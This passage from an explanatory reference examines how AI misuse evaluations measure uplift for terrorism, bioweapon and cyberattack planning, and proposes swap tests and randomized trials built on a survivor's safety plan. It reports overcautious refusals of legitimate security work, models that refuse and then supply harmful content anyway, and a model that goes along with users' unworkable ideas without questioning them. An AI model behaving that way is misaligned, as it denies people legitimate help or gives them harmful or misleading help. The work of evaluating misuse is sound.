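The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours, so comparisons between the models are rough.

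The critical failures are like the weak measures in Helen's plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of 6.6, the chance that a protocol has none is

(1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.0003

With an average of 4.3, it is

(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.007

The better model makes a flawless protocol more than twenty times as likely, but over 99% of protocols would still fail. A trial that counted only flawless protocols would probably miss the improvement. Something similar may have happened to Hong and colleagues, whose AI group got further through the steps but finished no more often. Plans could also improve for years with little visible effect, then start working fairly suddenly as the last few failures disappear.

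Anthropic reports only the total number of critical failures, not how many came from wrong facts and how many from steps that didn't fit together. A second exercise in April gives a better idea of what was missing. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological agent. The expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They noticed the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't yet tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

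Choosing well between approaches is a large part of combination, so this is evidence against the idea that AI is already good at it. A model that doesn't question the user's ideas is also a risk for Helen, who may be wrong about what her ex can see.

The latest evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, in which expert reviewers called the model very strong at choosing scenarios, "operational tradecraft" and logistics. Tradecraft normally includes working without being noticed, so this is the closest any of these evaluations comes to measuring concealment. But their assessment is an overall impression, with no separate score for concealment and no comparison with people working without AI.

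Another result in the same card makes the praise harder to interpret. Anthropic's STEM fellows also tried to design a harmful agent with the model, but reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, partly because of gaps in "operational considerations". One explanation is that the experts supplied some of the tradecraft themselves, by asking better questions and noticing bad answers. The fellows said they had to rely on their own knowledge to get useful information from the model.

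Anthropic also tested a protective task, in which five teams designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists, and each team worked with an expert in using LLMs. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

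This is fairly good evidence that a person with general training, working with an AI, can produce a plan much like a specialist's. It doesn't show how much the AI added, because no team worked without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but Hong and colleagues' trial shows why such beliefs need checking. The LLM experts may also have helped substantially, as the AI units may have helped Boko Haram.

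These exercises depend on very few judges. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero out of four. With only three judges, replacing one could change the result a great deal. The critique also faults Anthropic for not asking outsiders for a preliminary assessment of these capabilities.

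### Does any of this make attacks more successful?

Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubts that AI planning help has made harmful actors more effective. He told DW that AI may give a would-be attacker more information faster, but that an attack's success depends on many things and AI alone is unlikely to decide it. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't expect AI to cause many more attacks.

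People can easily miss this distinction when they count cases. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Finland in 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto. That attack belongs in any list of violence involving AI, but help with a manifesto doesn't make anyone better at carrying out an attack. To show that AI mattered, an investigator would have to show what the attacker would have done without it, which is rarely possible from a chat log.

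Other specialists also expect modest effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Graig Klein of Leiden University, who studies terrorists' use of AI, thinks AI is less likely to produce new kinds of attack than to improve what groups can already do. He still considers this dangerous because more efficient tactics can kill more people.

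Adam Hadley, who compared chatbots to a coach, puts more weight on speed, ease and completeness, and argues that people who lacked the time, resources or ability can now get much further. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* similarly argues that AI allows research on targets and methods at a level that conventional search engines didn't.

Dass and Hadley could both be right, because a person can get much further with AI and still fail. The trials found roughly this. RAND's novices gained most at the start, and Hong and colleagues' participants got through more steps but didn't finish more often. There is better evidence that AI helps people work faster and more easily than that it helps them produce complete plans, since none of the biologists with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol.

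It is less clear whether the least skilled people gain most. RAND's estimates suggest they do, but Hack The Box's results suggest the opposite. Some of Anthropic's reviewers thought Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Novices may therefore get the most help but also miss the most mistakes. The second RAND study suggests that AI agents could catch some of those mistakes themselves.

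For concealment, completeness probably matters more than speed, since one leak can be enough to expose someone. Computer Weekly quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, as saying that AI could give technical advice on avoiding surveillance in place of "a specialist human contact". He expects the gains to be incremental and to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. Juelich's interviews suggest that organised groups want this help too, but the interviews don't show who benefits more.

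In Hall's example, a lone attacker who asks a chatbot instead of a person benefits however good the advice is, because he has one fewer accomplice who might report him. But his questions may survive in a company's records or on his own devices. Court filings already show that a conversation about how to avoid getting caught can be used as evidence against the person who started it.

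## Do current misuse tests measure whole plans or separate facts?

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so most misuse tests don't include them. Evaluators give a model questions or tasks and grade its output. Most of these tests score separate facts, single answers or isolated technical tasks. A few score chains of decisions, but they involve computer networks rather than advice for a particular person.

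How much a test can reveal about tailoring depends on what the evaluators score. Helen's case could supply material for each kind of test:

| What evaluators score | Example | What the score can show about tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Can a photo file record where someone took the photo? | Nothing, because the right answer is the same for everyone. |
| One response | "How do I stop my ex finding my address?" | Whether the model uses the details in the question, if there are any. |
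| One technical task | Turn off location sharing on the boy's tablet. | Whether the model can adapt to a device, but not to a person. |
| A conversation | Helen mentions the tablet, the college and the court case in different messages. | Whether the model connects them, if the graders look for that. |
| A chain of dependent decisions | Copy the evidence, change the password, close the account. | Whether each choice takes account of the earlier ones. |

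### Exams

The simplest tests are exams. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* covers threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer systems and how. It has 5,483 items, many of them multiple-choice. Exams like this are cheap to run, and because each item has a correct answer, there is little to argue about in the marking.

A model could get full marks on an exam without being able to tailor advice, though. Exam marks also measure knowledge rather than uplift. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is hard to write questions that reflect real attacks and that models can't answer from memory.

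### One question, one answer

Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, released in July 2026, tries to measure uplift. The researchers sent 27 models prompts drawn from real terrorist cases, with no follow-up questions. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that 57% of responses were full refusals, and around a third gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find by web search. Apart from full refusals, the most common type of response, at 15% of the total, opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway.

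Press accounts differ on the number of prompts, partly because some count responses instead. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 from each model. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* gives the more exact figure of 2,339. The test was only in English and covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the researchers had listed.

The headline figure combines how often a model answers with how useful its answers are. Only 43% of responses were not full refusals. If 32% of all responses gave usable help, as DW reports, then about three-quarters of that 43% did. A model that knew a great deal but refused everything would look perfectly safe, which is reasonable in a test of safeguards but shows little about what the model could do.

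For the search baseline, the researchers used AI agents to run web searches equivalent to the prompt and compiled what a competent person could find in a similar time. They then graded the difference between this baseline and the model's answer. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also considered accuracy, since a confident wrong answer gives no uplift.

This baseline is more demanding than asking whether a fact is somewhere on the internet. But many users are less competent than the person assumed in the baseline, so the benchmark will understate how much a model helps them. The baseline also includes some of the combining, because the researchers have already gathered the search results in one place. An answer that only brought scattered public facts together might get little or no credit.

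The researchers also set the baseline separately for each prompt. If a plan takes a dozen questions, they can compare each answer with a web search, but the test doesn't compare the finished plan with the one the user would have made alone. They varied the user's stated purpose but not the user's circumstances, so the benchmark can't measure the tailoring gain.

Operational security is among the topics, but Tech Against Terrorism's summary figure combines it with planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Models complied with about two-thirds of the requests in that group, but a model can comply without providing uplift. Someone who asks how to keep messages private may get the same advice that EFF gives everybody, so the high figure may partly reflect how ordinary much operational security advice is.

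### A larger edition, further from plans

Tech Against Terrorism published a second edition of its test in October 2026, with 627 requests. It ranked 134 models, and LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that 162 were tested. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Only two models, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed.

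The pass mark is strict. A single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject is enough for a model to fail, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Suppose a model gives such an answer to one harmful request in a thousand, and that any of the 627 requests could trigger a failure. The chance that it fails is

1 − 0.999⁶²⁷ ≈ 0.47

So a model that refuses almost everything could still fail nearly half the time. That standard may be right for mass-casualty weapons, but the number of failures doesn't measure how much help a typical user would get.

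The new edition is also further from measuring plans. Tech Against Terrorism says the score reflects whether a model gave the requested answer, not whether anyone could use it. CBS News reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, while a copy with its safety training removed scored about 3. Removing safety training doesn't teach a model new facts or make it better at planning, so nearly all of the 94-point difference must come from the model's willingness to answer.

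Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, put the cost of the benchmark at $500. At that price, evaluators can test every new model within days of its release, which would be impossible with human trials. But a cheap test of whole plans would also need cheap grading, and experts disagree much more about how to grade a plan than about whether a model refused.

### Google DeepMind's fifty challenges

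In cybersecurity, evaluators often have the model carry out tasks itself instead of giving advice. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with the attack chain, the stages from studying a target to achieving the attacker's aim. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and used incident data and experts' estimates to identify the stages that require the most time or skill from attackers. They then chose 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at those stages.

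In each challenge, the model gets a goal, a description of a test system, and 30 turns to find a hidden piece of text. It can run one command per turn. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested in the March 2025 paper, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including four of the eight easy ones but only one of the 12 hard ones.

Unlike Tech Against Terrorism, Rodriguez and colleagues score operational security separately, by which they mean avoiding discovery, avoiding identification and adapting to circumstances. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 40% of the time on these challenges, compared with 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities.

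This is limited evidence that the model was better at hiding than at breaking in. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security challenges may have been easier because they depended less on long, error-free sequences of commands. Hiding outside a test usually means making no serious mistake for weeks, and we can't tell from 30 commands whether a model would manage that. The sample may also be tiny, since 40% could be as few as two successes out of five. The score measures hiding activity on computer systems, so we can infer little from it about whether a model could help a person hide from someone who knows her.

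The framework covers the whole attack chain, but many of its challenges test one skill in a small setting. Others simulate a network and require several skills at once, which is closer to testing a whole plan. The overall score of 11 out of 50 combines both kinds of challenge.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is now very old, and Google has published less detail about operational security in its later tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a later use of the framework, with eight challenges covering four skills, including operational security. The model tested there crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyber uplift, but not the more serious level that the warning is meant to precede.

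Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. The blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran the safety tests but only briefly summarized the results. Outsiders can learn from such an alert that a model has improved at something related to cyberattacks, but not whether it got better at hiding, writing software, or linking the steps together.

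### What a conversation can reveal

Late in 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots with users who seemed to be teenagers planning violence. The users' intent became clearer over several questions. Eight of the ten helped, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Gizmodo reports that Claude came closest to what the researchers wanted, refusing to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases.

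In one of those cases, the user asked where to buy a knife in Dublin. Claude refused because the user had earlier asked about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school. The answer to the knife question is public, and many people must have asked it for ordinary reasons such as cooking. A grader who saw only that question would find no uplift in the answer and probably no reason to refuse, so this test can detect a risk from the combination of questions that an exam or a single prompt can't.

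CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that within minutes a user can go from a vague violent impulse to "a more detailed, actionable plan". The test is weaker evidence for that, because the researchers chose the questions and their order, and so had already done much of the planning. Their results show how often a chatbot detects what its user is planning, not whether it could produce a plan itself. A chatbot would do well on this test by refusing the questions and badly by answering them all, however good it was at planning.

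Conversation tests can also cover the encouragement a coach gives. The Christchurch Call Foundation tested 11 chatbots for its Elevate benchmark. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, explains in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that much of the existing work was about operational help, so her team looked at how chatbots affect a person's motivation. By this measure, a chatbot could do real damage without offering any plan. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from the foundation's partner Digital Public Square, describes simulating whole conversations.

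### Linked decisions

Of these tests, *CyScenarioBench* comes closest to scoring a whole plan. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, builds the test's scenarios around attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions that must hold before each step. The company extracts the decisions attackers faced in real incidents and builds new environments so that models can't succeed from memory.

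The benchmark has three levels, in which a model must complete one task, follow one branch of the tree through several steps, or carry out a full simulated attack with several possible routes. At the highest level, defences react to what the model does, and simulated employees can become suspicious. Evaluators record whether the model takes the wrong branch, reaches a dead end, forgets a constraint or fails to recover from its own mistake.

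Mistakes like these could ruin Helen's plan, and a fact test would miss all of them. But Irregular's description is a working draft with no model scores, and the scenarios are private, so outsiders can't check how well the benchmark works. The company acknowledges that its environments are artificial and that its measures of how errors build up are still coarse.

Irregular also makes a doubtful argument for the benchmark. It says that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk because models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence. But if models fail at sequencing, tests of single tasks should overestimate the risk. Such tests would underestimate the risk from a model that adds little on any single task but is good at arranging tasks into a plan.

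Longer tests can show how well a model changes its approach after a failure, which a multiple-choice exam would not reveal. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to get stuck in loops, trying small variations on an approach that had failed. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which covers tests ranging from single challenges to simulated networks, reports that Claude Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach.

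The UK AI Security Institute's *CTI-REALM* also tests linked steps, in defensive work. An AI agent reads a threat report, finds the relevant data, and writes and tests a rule for detecting the attack. An early misreading can make every later step go wrong. But the test sets out the workflow's five stages in advance, so the model has less to decide than Helen does.

Even a perfect score on CyScenarioBench wouldn't show that a model can tailor advice to a person. The model does have to fit its plan to a situation, but it can learn about that situation by exploring a simulated network and seeing what happens. To advise Helen, it would have to ask her who set up the tablet, and she would have to know the answer.

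### Eight questions with no uplift

A model can therefore show no uplift on any single fact and still produce a plan that few users could write.

Suppose an evaluator breaks Helen's plan into eight factual questions, such as whether a tablet signed in to a shared account can upload photos, whether a login from a new device may send an alert, and whether a survivor should save evidence before cutting off an abuser's access. The model answers all eight correctly, but a competent person searching the web could do the same in an evening, using NNEDV, WomensLaw and the cloud company's help pages. The evaluator finds zero uplift on every question and concludes that the model adds nothing.

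But Helen can't tell from the eight answers what to do first. Her plan works only if she talks to a support worker, copies the evidence, changes the shared password and closes the account, in that order. Those four steps can go in 24 orders, and only one is right. Common sense rules out some of the others, but a frightened person who has just learned that her ex can read the account may well change the password first.

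Experts could still grade the model's plan far above the one Helen would have written alone, even though the evaluator made no mistakes on any question. The difference would come from how the model chose and ordered the measures, which none of the questions covered.

The same thing could happen with a harmful plan made entirely of public facts. A developer that relied on single-fact tests would then wrongly report that its model gave no uplift. This is only a possibility, because the case doesn't show how often models can write such plans, and the model in Anthropic's April 2026 exercise was poor at picking out workable approaches.

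### Planning a surprise party

If a test counted any well-integrated answer as uplift and treated high uplift as a warning sign, it would make ordinary helpfulness look dangerous.

Suppose a man wants to throw his wife a surprise party in six weeks. They share a calendar and a bank account, and their children can't keep a secret. A good AI would ask about all of this, suggest how to pay without spoiling the surprise, and tell him not to involve the children until the last day. This is a concealment plan fitted to one person's situation, and it would score very well for integration. So would a plan for moving house or revising for an exam. Helen's plan would be flagged just as a stalker's would. Scores would also rise as models improved, so evaluators would mostly be measuring how good models are at planning.

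False alarms also hinder legitimate security work. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told CBS News that when the company investigated an attack on its own servers, advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack. If developers treated good planning as a sign of danger, at-risk users would probably get more refusals like these.

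The objection is right that an integration score can't be used as a danger score, but that doesn't make single-fact tests any better at measuring uplift. The man with the party got real uplift, which was harmless because of what he wanted to do with it. Evaluators need to report how much a model helps separately from how much harm would result if the person in the misuse scenario got that help.

Tech Against Terrorism avoids part of this problem by starting with harmful requests, so its results don't include harmless plans, such as those for a party. Evaluators could also start with harmful requests, but grade complete plans instead of single answers and compare them with what the same user would have written without the model. This would work best where the request itself reveals the harm, as with a question about a weapon. Operational security is much harder to test, because a request to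 stay hidden may not mention any harm, and a grader who saw Helen's plan next to a fugitive's might not be able to tell them apart.

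## How can an evaluator detect the shift from facts to a tailored plan?

An evaluator can detect the shift by keeping the facts the same and varying only the model's information about the user. If the plans improve when the model has that information, tailoring accounts for some of their benefit. Otherwise, any benefit must come from something else, such as speed or clear writing.

The design below is this reference's own proposal, built from established methods. It has two parts: a swap test, which needs only a model and some expert graders, and a trial with people. Nobody seems to have run either on security advice, and the scores in the worked examples are illustrative. Every profile describes someone protecting herself, so nobody has to write a harmful plan.

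### Swapping plans between profiles

For the swap test, the evaluator writes a one-page profile of each of three people, covering their devices, money, work, deadlines and adversary. They could be Helen, a local reporter who gets threats from readers, and a woman in a shelter who borrows a phone and is hiding from her family. The model gets one profile at a time and the same request each time, to plan how to keep that person's address private. Experts then score each plan out of 100 for each person, without knowing whom the model wrote it for.

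| Plan written for | Score for Helen | Score for the reporter | Score for the woman in the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 74 | 46 | 54 |
| The reporter | 44 | 71 | 50 |
| The woman in the shelter | 53 | 53 | 65 |

The plans average 70 for their own users and 50 for the others, so

fit gap = 70 − 50 = 20

A model that gave all three people the same generic answer would have no gap. That answer might score 55 for Helen, 60 for the reporter and 65 for the woman in the shelter, but each column would contain the same number three times, so both averages would be 60.

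The gap shows that the plans differ in ways that matter, but not how much anyone gains from tailoring. If a plan scores 60 for Helen and 20 for everybody else, the gap is 40, but a generic answer that scores 60 for her would help her just as much. So the evaluator should also subtract the generic answer's score from the average score of plans written with a profile. Here the difference is 70 − 60 = 10, which is the tailoring gain for the model working alone.

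Helen and the reporter are so different that a model could produce a large gap just by recognising one as an abuse survivor and the other as a journalist, which a guide for a single group already does. A harder test would pair Helen with a woman whose profile lists the same job, son and shared account, but who still lives with her abuser. If the gap is large between Helen and the reporter but disappears between Helen and this woman, the model is tailoring its advice to groups rather than individuals.

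A plan that mentions a son and a college would reveal whom it is for if those details fit only one of the women. Using near-twins also avoids this problem, because the details fit both.

### Changing one fact

The evaluator can also change a single sentence in a profile and see how the plan changes. Suppose the boy's tablet has never had access to the shared cloud account. Switching the tablet off is no longer urgent, and Helen's ex must have heard about the bike some other way, so the plan should pay more attention to relatives and the school. The college staff page and the court papers are as much of a problem as before.

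Before they see the new plan, experts should write down which parts ought to change. Suppose they expect changes in three of its eight parts, and the model changes two of those three and one of the other five. It has then made two-thirds of the necessary changes and one unnecessary change. The evaluator needs both figures, because a model that rewrote the whole plan would make every necessary change and five unnecessary ones.

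Some of the differences will be due to chance, so the evaluator should run the original profile ten or twenty times to see how much the plan varies on its own. It also helps to test a change that shouldn't matter, such as making the boy ten instead of nine. If the change in age alters the plan as much as the tablet does, the model isn't responding usefully to Helen's situation.

The most revealing changes make a good step dangerous. If Helen still lived with her ex, changing the password on the shared account tonight could put her at immediate risk. A plan that kept that step might still earn most of the points for its other seven parts. HelpBench's scoring has the same weakness. Graders could cap the score, at 40 for example, for any plan with a step that would alert the abuser or destroy evidence.

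### Graders need to know the user

These methods work only if the graders read the user's profile. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference that makes, using health and financial advice. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model's answer includes a calorie deficit. That is probably fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

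The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions that contained no personal details. A judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users whose profiles it had read. The same answers averaged about 5 (safe) for the generic user, slightly higher for users with few vulnerabilities, and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users.

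The judge was another AI model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers didn't check its ratings against those of human experts. An AI that reads a list of someone's troubles might mark down any answer. The pattern was the same for all three models and for both health and money advice, so the direction is believable, but the two-point drop is not a precise estimate. The result also doesn't cover security advice.

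In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. The judge, still reading the full profile, scored the answers for highly vulnerable users at almost 4, up from 3. Scores for the least vulnerable users hardly changed. This is close to a measurement of tailoring gain, and it suggests that the gain occurs mostly among people at risk. An evaluator who tested only average users could easily miss this gain.

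With five facts in the question, advice for vulnerable users still scored about a point lower when the judge knew the profile than when it didn't. We can't tell whether the models needed more facts or used the ones they had poorly. The swap test avoids this ambiguity by giving the model the whole profile.

### A trial with people

The swap test can't show what people would get out of the model, which may be very different from what the test shows. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they liked, mostly search engines and health websites.

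The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next.

One reason was that users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user added more in just seven of those. Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct.

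These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But Bean and colleagues also found that cheaper tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. When another AI played the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on the ten medical problems were unrelated to real people's scores. So an evaluator can't replace the trial with a second chatbot playing Helen.

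In a trial of security advice, each participant would read a profile of one person and write a plan for that person within the same time limit. Everyone would get the same pack of facts, made up of public guides and help pages. Experts would check in advance that a careful reader could write an excellent plan from the pack alone. The evaluator would assign participants to groups at random.

| Group | What participants have besides the pack | Average score |
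|---|---|---|
| Guides alone | Nothing | B = 48 |
| General AI | An AI limited to general questions | G = 55 |
| Informed AI | An AI that has the person's profile | T = 73 |

With these scores,

uplift = T − B = 73 − 48 = 25

tailoring gain = T − G = 73 − 55 = 18

share due to tailoring = 18 ÷ 25 = 72%

It is hard to limit an AI to general questions, because participants can type in details from the profile. Software could check each message for these details and ask the participant to rephrase any message that contains them. Some details would still get through, which would raise G and make the tailoring gain look smaller than it is.

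*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, psychology and other fields, advises giving all groups the same interface except for the AI, so that a better interface isn't mistaken for a better model. It also advises measuring people's experience with AI beforehand and spreading experienced users evenly across the groups. The framework is untested, as the paper acknowledges, but most of its parts have long been used in other fields.

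Giving everyone the pack removes most of the benefit of having AI find the facts, which is a large part of what AI does for many people. If people without the pack scored 35 instead of 48, and G and T stayed the same, uplift would be 38 points and tailoring would account for only 47% of it. The 72% therefore applies to people who already have good guides in front of them. Adding a group with only an ordinary search engine would show how much the pack affects the result.

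Loading the profile into the AI also makes the test easier than Helen's situation, because she has to work out what to tell it. Another group could get the same AI without the profile and describe the situation themselves. If that group scored 62, it would gain only 7 of the 18 points, and the other 11 would be lost in the exchange between user and model. Kempermann and colleagues asked people which facts they would mention, and people chose nearly the same ones as professionals did. Judging by the medical trial, people may recognize the relevant facts in a list and still leave them out of a real conversation.

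Professional trainers should write plans for the same profiles, and the graders should score the plans without knowing who wrote them. If the trainers average 80, the informed AI has gained 25 of the 32 points that separate guides alone from a professional. If they average 60, which is below the informed AI's score, something is probably wrong with the scoring. Two or three trainers would be better than one, because the security experts in Redmiles and colleagues' study disagreed so much about priorities.

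Asking experts whether the AI's advice is as good as a professional's would be simpler, but the answer can be misleading. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon of whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks with four kinds of weapon. Enough of the model's instruction met an expert standard to pass the study's test in all four areas. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement in only one area when they compared people who had the model with people who had only public tools.

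Participants in the proposed trial would plan for somebody else, in a quiet room, using a written profile of her. Real survivors are frightened, but they also know things about their abusers that no profile contains. Profiles should at least include plenty of irrelevant detail, as the medical descriptions did, so that participants have to work out that the tablet matters.

### How many people it takes

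Scores vary from person to person, so a small trial can easily produce a difference by luck. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20, which means that about two-thirds of people are within 20 points of the average. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points (this is the trial's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people in each group is then

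n = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 10² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an 18-point gain would take about 20 people per group, while detecting a 5-point gain would take about 250. Poor grading also increases the number of people needed. If disagreement between graders raised the standard deviation to 25, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 98 people per group.

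*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims because early studies in a young field set precedents. That would raise the required number from 63 to about 107.

Even 107 might not be enough to test whether most of the uplift comes from tailoring. For that to be true, T − G must be more than half of T − B, which means T + B must be more than 2G. In the example, T + B is 121 and 2G is 110, so the claim holds by 11 points. But doubling G also doubles any error in it, and with 63 people per group, the margin of error on those 11 points is about 12. The trial could therefore show convincingly that tailoring helps without showing that it accounts for most of the uplift.

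Showing that would take about 156 people per group at the usual 5% significance level, or 468 in total. Making the general AI group twice as large as each of the others would reduce the total to about 416.

Few studies are that large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. It scored each plan using at least four ratings. At four ratings per plan, even the three groups of 63 would require 756 ratings.

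*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run with volunteers, that seeking statistical power doesn't make sense for uplift studies. It says these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

Evaluators have good reason to read the conversations, because a transcript can show things a score can't, such as that the AI never asked who set up the tablet, or that it warned a participant about the shared account and she ignored the warning. But describing twenty conversations can't settle whether most of the benefit comes from tailoring, because that is a question of amount. Developers also make yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a model. Still, an evaluator with money for only 30 participants should probably describe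 what the participants did rather than report a percentage.

### Refusals and polish

Graders may mistake a model's refusal to help for inability. Suppose a model refuses one request in five because a plan for staying hidden sounds suspicious, and the plans it does write average 70. If graders score each refusal as zero, the model's average is 56, lower than the generic answer's 60, and tailoring seems to make the advice worse.

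Leaving out refusals would also be misleading, because the model may refuse the hardest cases and because a refusal is a failure for a woman in Helen's position. The evaluator should report the refusal rate, the average for plans the model wrote, and the average with refusals included. In the trial, people the AI refuses to help should stay in their assigned group, since removing them would undo the benefit of random assignment.

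Refusal rates can also change during a trial. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model his or her team planned to study began refusing far more often after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the trial ends.

Developers can also test a model with its safeguards off. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk separately for a model that answers everything and for the same model with safeguards. Separate estimates help evaluators avoid the common mistake of confusing a less capable model with one that only answers less. For example, Amazon's model no longer crossed its thresholds after the company trained it further and strengthened its content filter, but that result could have either explanation.

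Polish causes the opposite error, because it makes a model look better at tailoring than it is. To measure this effect, the evaluator could take a generic plan, add mentions of Helen's son and her hearing date without changing the advice, and mix it in with the other plans without telling the graders. If the original generic plan scores 55 and the version with personal details scores 61, those details added 6 points, and perhaps only 12 of the 18 points gained from tailoring reflect better-tailored advice.

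An editor could also put all the plans into the same plain format, with a length limit, before grading. The same guidelines recommend removing anything that identifies the source, shuffling the order, and checking in advance that graders agree well enough. Gupta and colleagues brought in an extra expert whenever two graders' scores were far apart, for example by three points or more on an 11-point scale.

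Graders may agree only because they all like the same confident prose. The cap on dangerous plans helps because a grader has to name the step that would alert the abuser, and good writing doesn't make that step safer.

### Baselines that go out of date

The guides-alone group is only useful if its members don't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how companies report their chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now have AI built in, so people with "basic internet access" may be using it unintentionally. Participants can also open a chatbot at home, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

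Suppose a fifth of the guides-alone group secretly use an AI, give it the profile, and do as well as the informed AI group. B rises from 48 to 53, and the measured uplift falls from 25 points to 20. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, including laptops that can't reach AI websites and a chance at the end to admit cheating without losing payment or facing any other penalty. Running the trial in a single supervised afternoon avoids most of the problem.

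Even a fair baseline becomes outdated. If ordinary search improves until people without a chatbot score 60, uplift falls to 13 points although the model is as capable as before. That figure correctly measures what the model adds today, but not how much easier planning has become since 2022. One interviewee compared the danger to slowly boiling a frog. Five models in a row could each add 5 points to what was already available, and each would look harmless even though the total rose by 25.

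The evaluator can answer both questions by keeping two control groups. One would use the same printed pack every year, and the other would use whatever people normally use at the time, including AI search. The second group adds 63 people to each trial, which is a lot, but without the printed-pack group the evaluator can't compare this year's result with last year's.

### Would the results apply to harmful plans?

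Protective profiles make the tests safe to run and publish. A model that plans well for Helen can combine facts about a person, her adversary and her constraints, and there is no obvious reason why it could do that only for good causes. But these tests don't measure the gain in a misuse scenario, which could be quite different in size.

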